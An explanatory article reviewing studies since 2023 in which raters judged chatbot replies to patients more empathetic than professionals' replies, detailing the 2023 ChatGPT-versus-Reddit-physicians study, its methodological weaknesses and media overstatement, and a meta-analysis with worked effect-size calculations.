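# Studies rating chatbot replies as more empathetic than those of human professionals

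## What is compared, and what empathy means here

Since 2023, many researchers have shown readers a message from a patient or a person in distress together with two replies, one from a professional and one from a chatbot. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. In most of these studies, readers rated the chatbot's reply as more empathetic. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) gathered 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, a chatbot scored higher than the professionals by a statistically significant margin; the other two, both in dermatology, favoured the doctors. Newer models get similar results. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies by OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's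 Gemini 2.5 Pro as more empathetic than physicians' replies on the forum Reddit. These studies are solid evidence of how readers judge the replies, but it is much less clear whether a reply that reads as caring shows that the chatbot cares.

### Perceived empathy and its three components

These studies measure perceived empathy, meaning how empathetic a reader judges a reply to be, whatever the writer felt or intended. Empathy itself is broader and more disputed. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) found that some definitions require conscious attention to the other person. Others require an accurate reading of that person's feelings, or helpful action, and some scholars drop one or more of these requirements. Most accounts separate three components, which *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) defines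 clearly.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reprints a real post that helps to tell them apart. It came from a 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta. The patient had just read that people not treated for it in infancy live to 35 on average, and was panicking.

Cognitive empathy means recognising and understanding what someone else feels. A reply to this patient might include "Reading that number at 28 must have been frightening." Emotional empathy means sharing the feeling while knowing that it belongs to the other person, as in "My own heart sank when I read your message." Motivational empathy, also called empathic concern or compassion, means being concerned for someone's welfare and ready to act on that concern, as in "I want to see you through this, so write to me as soon as the scan is back."

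(All three sentences are invented.) A reader can check the first against the patient's own words. The second is about the writer's feelings and the third is about what the writer will do next week, so a reader can't check either from the text alone. Rubin and colleagues expect AI to do well at recognising emotions. They argue that current systems have no feelings to share and no concern to express, partly because replying takes the system no effort and anyone else would get an equally warm reply. This argument is about what a model is and what it is disposed to do, so it could be right even if every rater gave the chatbot the highest score for empathy.

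Researchers can measure each component separately. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had participants read relationship advice and rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with one statement per component. The statements were that the author "seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee", seems to experience similar emotions or situations, and seems motivated to engage empathetically. The ratings therefore measure participants' impressions of the author. In most health care studies, researchers instead ask a single question about empathy as a whole and leave the rater to decide what counts.

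How much a high rating proves therefore depends partly on the definition of empathy. Health care usually defines it as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that to the patient, according to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), and a chatbot could plausibly do this without feeling anything. Schaich Borg and Read also cite a view from therapy that only the receiver can judge empathy. On that view, a high rating from the patient would show that a reply was empathetic, but a high rating from a stranger who read the exchange later would not. Most of the ratings in this literature come from strangers.

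### The standard design

Most of the studies follow a template close to the one that Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) used in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, which set OpenAI's ChatGPT against doctors on a public forum. It runs like this:

1. Researchers collect real messages from a forum, a patient portal or an email archive, each with the reply that a professional gave at the time.
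2. They paste each message into the chatbot and save the answer. They open a fresh session every time, so that earlier questions cannot influence the reply.
3. They hide the authors. This means deleting phrases that give the game away (such as "I'm an artificial intelligence"), labelling the texts "response 1" and "response 2", and putting them in random order.
4. Raters read the message and both replies, then score each reply for empathy, commonly from 1 to 5. Often several people score the same reply and the researchers average their scores.
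5. The researchers compare the chatbot's average with the professionals' average.

A rating made this way is blinded, meaning that nobody has told the rater whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text. The rater may still guess from the style. To limit this, Festor and colleagues started with 2,170 pieces of advice, half by people and half by OpenAI's GPT-4, and kept the 50 of each that earlier readers had judged most likely to be human. All of them had been written under instructions to sound human. Those readers generally judged both sets human, but the human texts averaged 4.87 and the GPT-4 texts 4.40 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely human-written". Studies that use the chatbot's first answer without this selection have less protection against guessing.

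The template also captures only one message and one answer, whereas a consultation goes back and forth. When Ruben and colleagues reused material from the 2023 forum study, they left out replies that asked the patient for more information, since a question implies that the conversation continued. Only 12 of the original 195 replies did this, so the effect on the averages is probably small. Still, asking questions is a common way for doctors to show interest in a patient, and it is hard to score in a study of single replies.

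### Where the studies differ

Studies that share this template can still measure different things, partly because they use different raters. The raters in the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed included clinicians, patients standing in for the person who had asked, lay people and medical students. All of them were third parties who judged replies written to somebody else. Ruben and colleagues tried to approximate the recipient's view by telling their 1,454 online participants to imagine that they were the patient. Festor and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people wrote about an emotional experience of their own and then rated the reply they received.

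The scales differ in length and wording. Ayers and colleagues asked about "the empathy or bedside manner provided". Other questions in the review by Howcroft and colleagues concern how "empathetic or friendly" a reply is, how compassionate it is, or whether it considers the patient's perspective. These questions could produce different ratings, since a cheerful but dismissive reply could score well on friendliness and badly on compassion.

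Some of the professionals were volunteers answering strangers on a forum. Others were reception nurses, or patient relations officers responding to complaints. The professionals were replying to their own patients, with access to the records and history of care, in only two of the 15 studies. A doctor who quickly writes two lines to a stranger has no reason to expect that anyone will later score the reply for empathy, and a low score is weak evidence about how the same doctor treats patients in a clinic.

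Finally, most researchers don't tell raters who wrote the replies. Others label each reply with an author, who may not be the real one, and vary the label independently of the actual source. Ruben and colleagues did this with four groups: some participants read a chatbot's reply and others a physician's, and within each set, some were led to believe that a chatbot had written it and others that a physician had. This design separates the effect of the words from the effect of beliefs about who wrote them. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, concludes that raters find AI-written text more empathetic than human-written text, but rate a text lower when they believe AI wrote it.

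### How a chatbot comes to write as it does

A chatbot's manner comes from its training and its instructions. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing, including letters of condolence, medical leaflets and a lot of forum advice. The model can then write in almost any tone, including a curt one. Preference training narrows that range. People or automated systems compare or score possible replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. Whoever deploys the chatbot can add instructions about its role and the tone and length of its replies.

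In a study, the researchers deploy the chatbot and choose its instructions. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* used questions from a German medical website and ended each one by asking ChatGPT to write as if it were a physician. Howcroft and colleagues report that the studies in their review did not tell the chatbots to emphasise empathy, so the warmth in those replies was mostly there by default.

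Developers use preference training to tune a model towards text that its judges like, and an empathy study then shows the model's text to new judges. The doctors on the forum had not been trained this way. A good score for the model is therefore roughly what one would expect, whatever else is true of the system.

### Reading the numbers

Studies measure empathy on different scales, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 10, so reviewers need a common unit. They usually use the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average.

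Suppose chatbot replies average 3.6 on a five-point scale and doctors' replies average 2.8, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1. The SMD is (3.6 − 2.8) / 1 = 0.8. If the scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same 0.8-point gap would give an SMD of 1.6. Cohen's d and Hedges' g are versions of this measure, and Hedges' g includes a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but Lakens (2013) warns in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that these benchmarks are arbitrary.

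An SMD converts into something easier to picture: the chance that a randomly chosen chatbot reply outscores a randomly chosen human one. Statisticians call this the probability of superiority. The formula, as in RDocumentation's *d_to_common_language*, a manual page for the statistical language R, is

P = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The √2 is there because the comparison involves two random draws. Take one chatbot score and one human score, and subtract. Measured in standard deviations, the result averages d. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1 + 1 = 2, so its own standard deviation is √2. The chance that it comes out above zero is then Φ(d / √2). For the invented example, 0.8 / √2 is about 0.57, and Φ(0.57) is about 0.71. The chatbot's reply would win 71 times in 100 and the doctor's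 29. The average SMD that Howcroft and colleagues calculated, 0.87, gives 73%.

That percentage compares one reply drawn at random from each group, and the two replies need not answer the same patient. The formula also assumes bell-shaped scores with equal spreads, whereas real ratings are whole numbers that often tie and may cluster towards one end of the scale. In simulations, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (*Not normal*, 2026) found that the converted probability can be substantially biased when scores are lopsided or the spreads differ, while d itself was robust.

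Studies also differ in the divisor they use to calculate d. Ruben and colleagues report a d of 0.56 for empathy, from averages of 3.25 for the chatbot and 2.60 for physicians. They divided the gap between these averages by the standard deviation of the differences between paired replies. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores themselves gives about 0.83, which is better for comparing with an SMD from another study.

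Experiments that vary several things at once often report partial eta squared, which is the variation explained by one factor (such as the actual source) as a share of that variation plus whatever the analysis leaves unexplained. The usual benchmarks are 0.01 for small, 0.06 for medium and 0.14 for large, but they can be very misleading here. Festor and colleagues compared GPT-4's advice with human advice on cognitive empathy and found a d of 0.50, a medium effect, but a partial eta squared of 0.31, more than twice the benchmark for a large one. Partial eta squared is so high because the analysis compares the effect of the source mainly with differences between texts, and leaves out much of the disagreement between individual raters. Among individual ratings, a d of 0.50 corresponds to only about 6% of the variation.

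## The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with doctors on a public forum

The study that brought this question to wide public attention appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ayers and colleagues, most of them at the University of California San Diego, wanted to know whether a chatbot could help doctors handle electronic messages from patients. The number of these messages had risen 1.6-fold during the COVID-19 pandemic, and each added 2.3 minutes of work in the health record.

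The researchers took their questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members, where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators verify the credentials of health professionals. They could not use messages from a clinic because ChatGPT did not comply with US privacy rules for health records, and removing identifying details might have changed the questions.

### How the comparison worked

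Ayers and colleagues drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, each with a member's question and a verified physician's answer. Thirteen exchanges had two physician replies, and the researchers kept only the first (including the second made almost no difference). ChatGPT was not yet public in October 2022, so the doctors are very unlikely to have had a chatbot's help. On 22 and 23 December the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had superseded that model by the day of publication, as the cardiologist Eric Topol pointed out in a post excerpted in Guts and Growth's *Answering Patient Questions* (2023).

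Five of the study's own authors, four doctors and a nurse practitioner, rated the replies. Three of them judged each exchange, for a total of 585 evaluations. They first chose the better reply, then rated each reply for the quality of its information and then for empathy. The order could matter, since a rater who has just chosen one reply as better may be inclined to give it higher ratings for quality and empathy.

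### The scores and the figure of 9.8

The raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the evaluations. On average, they rated the chatbot's replies 4.13 out of 5 for quality and the physicians' replies 3.26. The gap was wider for empathy, where the chatbot averaged 3.65 and the physicians 2.15.

That 1.5-point gap is very large by the usual standards. For two groups of n scores each, the SMD is t × √(2/n), where t is the statistic from a standard test of the difference between two averages. Ayers and colleagues report a t of 18.9, so the SMD is 18.9 × √(2/195), or about 1.9. The SMD is this large partly because each reply's score is the average of three raters' scores. These averages vary less from reply to reply than one rater's scores do, so the gap is divided by a smaller standard deviation. Ruben and colleagues showed material from the study to online participants, who also rated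 the chatbot's replies higher for both empathy and quality.

The university's press release and several news stories gave a more dramatic figure, that the chatbot's replies were empathetic 9.8 times as often as the physicians'. Ayers and colleagues calculated this by counting replies with an average empathy score of 4 or higher, meaning "empathetic" or "very empathetic". The chatbot had 88 such replies (45.1%) and the physicians had 9 (4.6%).

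The ratio of 9.8 depends heavily on the cut-off of 4. The chatbot's average of 3.65 is just under the cut-off, so nearly half its replies reach it. The physicians' average is almost two points below, and only their most unusual replies reach it. With a cut-off of 3, the shares would be 85.1% and 19.5%, and empathetic replies would be 4.4 times as common from the chatbot. The ratio also depends on only nine replies from physicians. The 95% confidence interval for the physicians' share runs from 2.1% to 7.7%, or about 4 to 15 replies. Compared with the chatbot's 88, those counts would give ratios of 22 and about 6. The difference in averages is much more stable and describes the result better.

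Ayers and colleagues also write that the physicians' replies were "41% less empathetic". This figure is the 1.5-point gap divided by the chatbot's average score of 3.65. Such a percentage only makes sense if zero means no empathy, but on this scale "not empathetic" scores 1. If the five options were scored from 0 to 4, the same answers would make the physicians' replies 57% less empathetic.

The authors also wrongly describe scores below 3 as "less than slightly empathetic", and report that 80.5% of the physicians' replies fell there. On their scale, 2 means "slightly empathetic" and 3 means "moderately empathetic", so these replies were less than moderately empathetic. Anyone who takes the phrase literally will conclude that four in five doctors showed almost no empathy, when the average physician's reply scored a little above "slightly empathetic".

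### Bleach in the eye

Ayers and colleagues printed six of the exchanges with their scores. In one, a person whose eye was irritated and dry after they splashed bleach in it asked about the risk of going blind.

In about 30 words, the physician tells the patient that things will probably be fine and that any chemical or foreign body in the eye should be flushed out, and gives the phone number for Poison Control, the US poisoning helpline.

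ChatGPT's answer is about 200 words long. It opens with an expression of sorrow about the accident, then explains why and how to rinse the eye. The patient should hold it open and run a gentle stream of water from the inner corner to the outer one for at least 15 minutes. The answer also lists the symptoms that need immediate medical attention and suggests artificial tears or an ointment if the eye is only irritated and dry. It ends with reassurance that blindness is unlikely.

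All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer. They gave it 4.67 for empathy, against 2.33 for the physician's, and 4.00 against 3.33 for quality. (An average of 4.67 from three raters means two fives and a four.)

The most obvious possible reason for ChatGPT's higher empathy score is its expression of sorrow, since the physician offered nothing like it. ChatGPT's answer also mentions the patient's fear of blindness, though only at the end. The physician's reply opens with reassurance, but it is vaguer. The rinsing instructions could seem caring too, because they cover what a frightened person at a sink needs to know. Or the raters may simply have responded to the amount of text. The physician also gave the patient a helpline number, which is arguably the most caring thing in either reply, but it seems to have done little for the physician's score.

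The other five exchanges help to narrow this down a little.

| Question about | Raters preferring the chatbot | Empathy, chatbot / physician | Quality, chatbot / physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach splashed in an eye | 3 of 3 | 4.67 / 2.33 | 4.00 / 3.33 |
| Blow to the head | 3 of 3 | 4.67 / 2.33 | 4.33 / 4.67 |
| Swallowed toothpick | 3 of 3 | 4.33 / 2.00 | 4.67 / 3.33 |
| Lump on the penis | 3 of 3 | 3.33 / 1.67 | 5.00 / 3.33 |
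| Pain and bleeding near the tailbone | 2 of 3 | 2.00 / 1.33 | 4.00 / 3.00 |
| Lingering cough | 1 of 3 | 3.00 / 2.67 | 4.00 / 3.67 |

ChatGPT's reply about the head injury contains no sympathy and doesn't mention how the patient might feel. It recommends an examination, describes concussion, lists warning signs and advises rest. It still got 4.67 for empathy, the same as the reply that began with an expression of sorrow. The physician had sent a bare list of warning signs, which the raters scored higher for quality, yet all three preferred the chatbot's reply. So when they rated empathy, they seem to have been giving credit for something like thoroughness or full sentences.

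Long replies did not always score well, though. ChatGPT's long reply to the tailbone question began by telling the patient that the symptoms were not normal, later mentioned anal cancer as a possible cause, and scored 2.00. On the cough question, two of the three raters preferred the physician, who made the specific suggestion that it might be mild asthma and that an inhaler was worth trying, while ChatGPT gave general advice about fluids and humidifiers. Six of the 195 exchanges are too few to establish what the raters were rewarding, but they give reason to doubt that the empathy score measured kind words.

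### How much of the gap is length?

The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. A quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer, which left little room to express empathy.

Ayers and colleagues tested whether length explained the result by analyzing only the exchanges with longer physician replies. When the physician's reply was longer than the median, raters preferred the chatbot's in 71.4% of evaluations, compared with 78.6% overall. When it was among the longest quarter, they preferred the chatbot's in 62.0% (confidence interval 54.0% to 69.3%). Longer physician replies also scored higher for empathy and quality, but still significantly below the chatbot's.

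This check does not compare replies of equal length. The longest quarter of physician replies starts at about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168 words, so even in the subset most favourable to the doctors, most doctors probably wrote much less than the chatbot. James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, concluded in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* that ChatGPT might not win a comparison at equal length. He may be right, but the trend can't be confidently extended that far. Physicians who wrote more may also have been more interested in the case or better at explaining, and cutting ChatGPT's replies to 60 words would not necessarily remove what the raters liked.

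The researchers warn that raters could have "erroneously associated" length with empathy. Whether this is an error depends on who wrote the reply. When a busy doctor writes four paragraphs to a stranger, the effort is evidence of concern. A chatbot can produce 200 words with almost no effort, so a reader shouldn't infer concern from the length of its reply.

Ratings of quality and empathy were also correlated, at 0.59 for the physicians' replies and 0.32 for the chatbot's. Squaring these figures shows that the two ratings shared about 35% and 10% of their variation. Perhaps doctors who took more care over the information also took more care over the tone, or perhaps a good overall impression raised both scores. The chatbot's lower correlation may reflect the narrow range of its quality ratings rather than a clearer distinction between quality and empathy by the raters. More than three quarters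 of its replies averaged 4 or higher for quality, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the two measures hardly varies.

### The raters and what they could judge

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. Nobody had tested the two rating scales beforehand. The raters were coauthors, and no patients rated the replies, although patients may judge empathy differently from professionals. Each question came without the history a doctor usually has with a patient.

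A clinician writing for JournalFeed's *ChatGPT vs Physician Message Responses* thought that using coauthors as raters "introduces clear bias", even with blinding. Two of the five raters had helped to design the study, and a third, Michael Hogarth, advised a company that makes health care chatbots, as Ayers and colleagues disclosed. This would matter little if the raters could not tell which reply was which, but they knew that every pair contained one reply from ChatGPT, and one reply was usually about four times as long as the other. Davenport thought that length and style "surely made it obvious in practice" which reply was ChatGPT's.

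Later evidence supports him. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, the researchers asked three blinded evaluators to identify the chatbot's replies. One recognised 69 of 70 and the other two recognised all 70. The median lengths were 186 and 77 words, a smaller ratio than on the forum. Ayers and colleagues report no such check, so nobody knows how often their raters guessed correctly, or whether their guesses raised or lowered the scores. People tend to rate a text lower when they believe AI wrote it, but researchers who hope to show that a tool is useful might rate it higher.

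The study's treatment of accuracy is a separate problem. In the first online version, the authors stated that the evaluators had not assessed the chatbot's replies for accuracy or fabricated information. In the final version, they wrote that the evaluators had not done so "independently and specifically", but had considered accuracy as part of their quality ratings and overall preference. The toothpick exchange shows that these ratings were a weak check on accuracy. The physician wrote that after two to six hours the toothpick had probably reached the intestines. ChatGPT replied that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. Davenport judged the physician's answer more accurate, but the evaluators gave ChatGPT's the higher score for quality, 4.67 against 3.33.

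### Was it a fair contest?

Critics also objected to using doctors' forum posts as the comparison. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) argued that the physicians had written in the usual style of a social network, while ChatGPT used its standard conversational tone. Telling ChatGPT to write like a Reddit user might have made the results more comparable. Davenport similarly argued that the doctors knew their answers were public, whereas ChatGPT's developers designed it for a conversation with one person.

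Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at Bath, told the Science Media Centre that the comparison was fair in one respect, since the doctors and ChatGPT were given the same question and nothing else about the patient. Members of the research team said that the forum exchanges resembled what they saw in their own clinical work, according to UC San Diego's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*. But Cristianini added that GPT models are trained to answer written prompts, which is only a small part of what doctors do.

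The objection is strong if the study is meant to rank doctors against chatbots. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, physicians' replies on Reddit did worse than those of much newer models on everything except the use of references. Because they did worse on nearly every measure, not just warmth, the physicians' replies look hurried, which makes forum posts an easy standard to beat on empathy. This does not make the finding false, since people who post on such a forum do receive these replies.

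Vannacci and colleagues also argued, as Rubin and colleagues later did, that a chatbot can write empathetically without sharing a patient's emotions. They also denied that it understands those emotions, partly because they thought language models cannot reason about what they write. That argument is much harder to defend for the models of 2026 than it was for GPT-3.5. The study's design could not have tested whether a chatbot shares or understands a patient's emotions. The journal also published a letter by Cadiente, Chen and Pilkington (2023) and a reply by Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023), both under the same title.

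### From drafting tool to "better than real doctors"

The authors suggested that a chatbot could draft replies for physicians or support staff to edit. They called for randomised trials to test whether this improved replies, reduced burnout or helped patients, and wrote that definitive conclusions about clinical use would require more research.

Some of the researchers made stronger claims in public than in the paper. Ayers said that ChatGPT "wins in a landslide" in an interview for DePeau-Wilson's *ChatGPT Answers Beat Physicians' on Info, Patient Empathy, Study Finds* (2023), though he also called the work a "phase zero study". In the university's press release, a coauthor who had been one of the raters praised ChatGPT's "nuanced and accurate information", although the study did not measure accuracy separately. Another coauthor, Adam Poliak, kept to the paper's conclusion in the same release,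 saying that the answer was a physician using ChatGPT.

Headlines widened the claim again. Fox News' *ChatGPT found to give better medical advice than real doctors* (2023) presented a preference among five raters as a finding about medical advice. Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* quotes another headline, in which ChatGPT outperforms physicians in "compassion". A subheading in Newser's *In ChatGPT vs. Actual Doctors, an 'Unexpected' Result* (2023) attributed the ratings to patients, although the story correctly described a panel of health professionals. Some outlets were more careful. ScienceAlert suggested only that a chatbot might outdo a busy volunteer at giving "the impression of a caring bedside manner", which is close to what the raters judged.

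The mistaken belief that patients rated the replies has persisted. In *Empathy in the Age of AI*, the bioethicist John Lantos recalls a study in which patients rated replies to their own medical questions. Such ratings would have been much stronger evidence, because patients can say whether a reply comforted them. Some academic literature also describes the study generously. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* repeats the figures of 45.1% and 4.6% and credits the study with a "rigorous design".

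Even the modest proposal that clinicians edit chatbot drafts went beyond the data, since no clinician in the study did so. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who discussed chatbots in a commentary published the same day, told Stanford Medicine that researchers should evaluate how using such systems affects patients and clinicians, rather than the systems themselves. But UC San Diego Health was already starting to use AI drafts when the study came out. Three years later, a Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics and found that AI drafts do not consistently save clinicians work and sometimes add editing, according to C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*.

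## Blinded ratings pooled across studies

Ayers and colleagues used one forum, one model and five raters from their own team, so their result needed repeating, and other researchers soon repeated it. Howcroft and colleagues searched seven databases up to November 2024 for studies that compared LLM chatbots with health professionals on empathy. They included only studies that started from real patients' words rather than questions invented by researchers. Of 987 records, 15 studies qualified. Thirteen favoured a chatbot, and two, both in dermatology, did not.

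A count like this gives a small difference the same weight as a large one. To estimate the size of the gap, Howcroft and colleagues ran a meta-analysis, converting each study's result to an SMD and taking a weighted average. They left out one of the dermatology studies because it had only counted empathetic phrases and gave too few figures to pool. They also left out a cancer study that had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions, because including both results would have counted the same doctors' replies twice. The remaining 13 studies gave an average SMD of 0.87 in the chatbots' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20.

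### What the 73% means

The formula for the probability of superiority gives the review's figure of 73%, since Φ(0.87 / √2) = Φ(0.615) = 0.73. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 65% and 80%.

The 73% describes empathy ratings, not the share of patients who would rather hear from a chatbot. He and colleagues (2024) compared replies to questions about autism, and GPT-4 scored well above the physicians for empathy. Yet the evaluators preferred the physicians' reply 46.9% of the time and GPT-4's 34.9%, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review by Richter and colleagues. They preferred the reply from ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, the rest of the time. The physicians' replies had scored slightly higher for usefulness, which may have mattered more to the evaluators than empathy.

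Howcroft and colleagues also describe the gap as roughly two points on a ten-point scale. A gap of 0.87 standard deviations equals two points only if the ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.3. Xu and colleagues (2024), who studied questions about lupus, used a scale from 0 to 10 and found a gap of 0.46 points.

### How widely the studies disagree

The 13 results are far apart. In this table, which uses the review's figures, a positive SMD favours the chatbot.

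| Questions about | Professionals | Model | SMD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital | Patient relations officers | GPT-4 | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) |
| General health, on Reddit | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) |
| General health, on a German website | Physicians | GPT-4 | 1.44 (1.13 to 1.76) |
| Blood test results | Physicians | GPT-4 | 1.44 (1.12 to 1.75) |
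| Thyroid conditions | Surgeons | GPT-4 | 1.42 (0.85 to 1.99) |
| Mental health | Licensed therapists | GPT-4 | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.21) |
| Breast reconstruction | Plastic surgeons and other clinicians | GPT-4 | 0.83 (−0.09 to 1.75) |
| Autism | Physicians | GPT-4 | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Outpatient reception | Reception nurses | GPT-3.5 | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) |
| Internal medicine, by patient portal | Doctors, nurses and other staff | GPT-4 | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.80) |
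| Lupus | Rheumatologists | GPT-4 | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Skin conditions | Dermatologists | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) |

The same formula gives the chatbot a 93% chance of winning in the first row, 54% in the multiple sclerosis study and 24% in the last row, so an average of 73% describes none of these settings well.

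Statisticians call this disagreement heterogeneity and often report it as I², the share of the variation between results beyond what chance would produce. Here I² is 97%, so small samples explain almost none of the disagreement, and the studies were measuring gaps of different sizes.

However, I² depends on how precise the studies are, so very precise studies can produce a high I² even when their results differ by little. Some of the precision here is also misleading. The multiple sclerosis study has a very narrow confidence interval because more than 1,100 patients took part, but they all judged replies to the same four emails, so the interval applies to those replies and gives very little information about replies to other emails.

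The pooled average also depends on the statistical model. Howcroft and colleagues used a random-effects analysis, which allows the true gap to vary between settings and, when it varies this much, gives every study a similar weight. A model with a single true gap would weight studies by precision alone. With the published figures, it would give an average of only about 0.60, because the multiple sclerosis and reception studies would receive over 70% of the weight. Random effects is the better choice for these results, but its 0.87 is an average over whichever settings researchers happened to study.

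### What to expect in a new setting

The confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20 shows how precisely the studies estimate the average gap. A hospital comparing a chatbot with its own staff needs a prediction interval, the range where the true gap in one new setting would probably fall. The review does not give one, but it reports enough figures to calculate one for the GPT-4 studies.

Nine studies tested GPT-4, with an average SMD of 1.03 and a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.35. Their tau-squared (τ²), the variance of the true gap from one setting to another, is 0.19. Its square root is about 0.44, so a typical setting differs from the average by nearly half a standard deviation. The prediction interval is

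mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and t is a multiplier that allows for the small number of studies. The confidence interval is 0.64 wide, and dividing by 3.92 gives an SE of 0.163. Then √(0.19 + 0.163²) is about 0.465. For nine studies t is 2.36, and 2.36 × 0.465 is 1.10. The interval therefore runs from 1.03 − 1.10 to 1.03 + 1.10, or about −0.1 to 2.1.

GPT-4 and the professionals would score about the same at the bottom of that range, while at the top GPT-4's reply would be rated higher 93% of the time. Only a small part of the interval lies below zero, so GPT-4 would quite likely score higher in a similar new study, but the size of its lead is nearly unpredictable.

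Adding the GPT-3.5 studies makes the prediction worse. The published SMDs and their intervals imply a τ² of about 0.33 for all 13 studies, which gives a prediction interval from −0.4 to 2.2. On these figures, the professionals would be rated more empathetic in about one in 12 new settings.

This calculation is approximate because nine or 13 studies give only a rough estimate of τ². It also assumes that the true gaps follow a bell curve and that the new setting resembles those already studied, which may not be true of a clinic where doctors know their patients and have time to write.

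### Does the model matter?

The four GPT-3.5 studies had an average SMD of 0.51, which was lower than that of the GPT-4 studies and not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.14 to 1.16). This does not establish that GPT-4 writes more empathetically, because the difference between the two groups of studies was not significant either (p = 0.16), and they involved different doctors, patients and raters. The dermatology study also pulled the GPT-3.5 average down sharply.

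The omitted cancer study is more informative because it tested both models on the same questions. *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (Chen, Parsa and colleagues, 2024) used 200 questions from r/AskDocs, each with a verified physician's reply. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude answered the same questions, with instructions to keep to the physicians' average length of 125 words. Six cancer and palliative care specialists rated the replies from 1 to 5, with three specialists rating each reply. As in the first forum study, the raters were coauthors.

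| Source | Overall empathy | Emotional empathy | Cognitive empathy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.43 | 2.36 | 2.46 | 125 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.17 | 3.18 | 3.12 | 136 |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 140 |
| Claude | 3.62 | 3.63 | 3.49 | 198 |

Claude scored highest among the chatbots. Howcroft and colleagues report this correctly in their table of studies, but their text wrongly ranks GPT-4 first. Claude's replies exceeded the word limit, so its lead may be partly due to their length.

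On these questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored only 0.11 points apart, but both scored at least 0.74 points higher than the forum physicians. The confidence intervals imply SMDs of about 1.15 for GPT-3.5 and 1.26 for GPT-4. Both are above the averages for their groups, so leaving the study out probably lowered the pooled result a little.

Scoring cognitive and emotional empathy separately barely distinguished the sources. Specialists even scored Claude slightly higher on emotional than on cognitive empathy, so they seem to have judged how emotionally engaged the text sounded.

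### The quality of the studies

Howcroft and colleagues assessed the 15 studies with ROBINS-I, a standard tool for judging bias in non-randomised research. They rated nine at moderate risk of bias and six at serious risk. None was rated low risk, which would have meant it was comparable to a well-run randomised trial.

The serious group appears to be the four studies that used Reddit and two in which a person checked the chatbot's replies and blocked unsafe ones. Reddit is a problem partly because people who post there may be desperate or unable to get timely care. Human checking makes it hard to tell how much of the result is due to the chatbot.

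These weaknesses may have inflated the average of 0.87. Four of the six serious-risk studies are in the pool, and the simple average of their SMDs is about 1.3, compared with about 0.7 for the other nine. The chatbots' advantage is still substantial without those four studies, although the size of the overall average partly depends on them. The other nine include both the highest and lowest results in the pool, which suggests that bias only partly explains why the results differ.

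Both groups of studies have other problems. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, and nine used convenience samples without calculating beforehand how many ratings they needed. Howcroft and colleagues also considered whether the chatbots had an unfair advantage because their training data contained the public forum exchanges. They thought the effect was probably minimal and pointed out that copying the doctors' replies would have made the chatbots sound less empathetic.

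### Trained responders and paid writers

The doctors' task in many of these studies was to give medical information, and nobody had asked them to be comforting. Experiments on emotional support are a harder test for chatbots because the human writers are trying to be empathetic.

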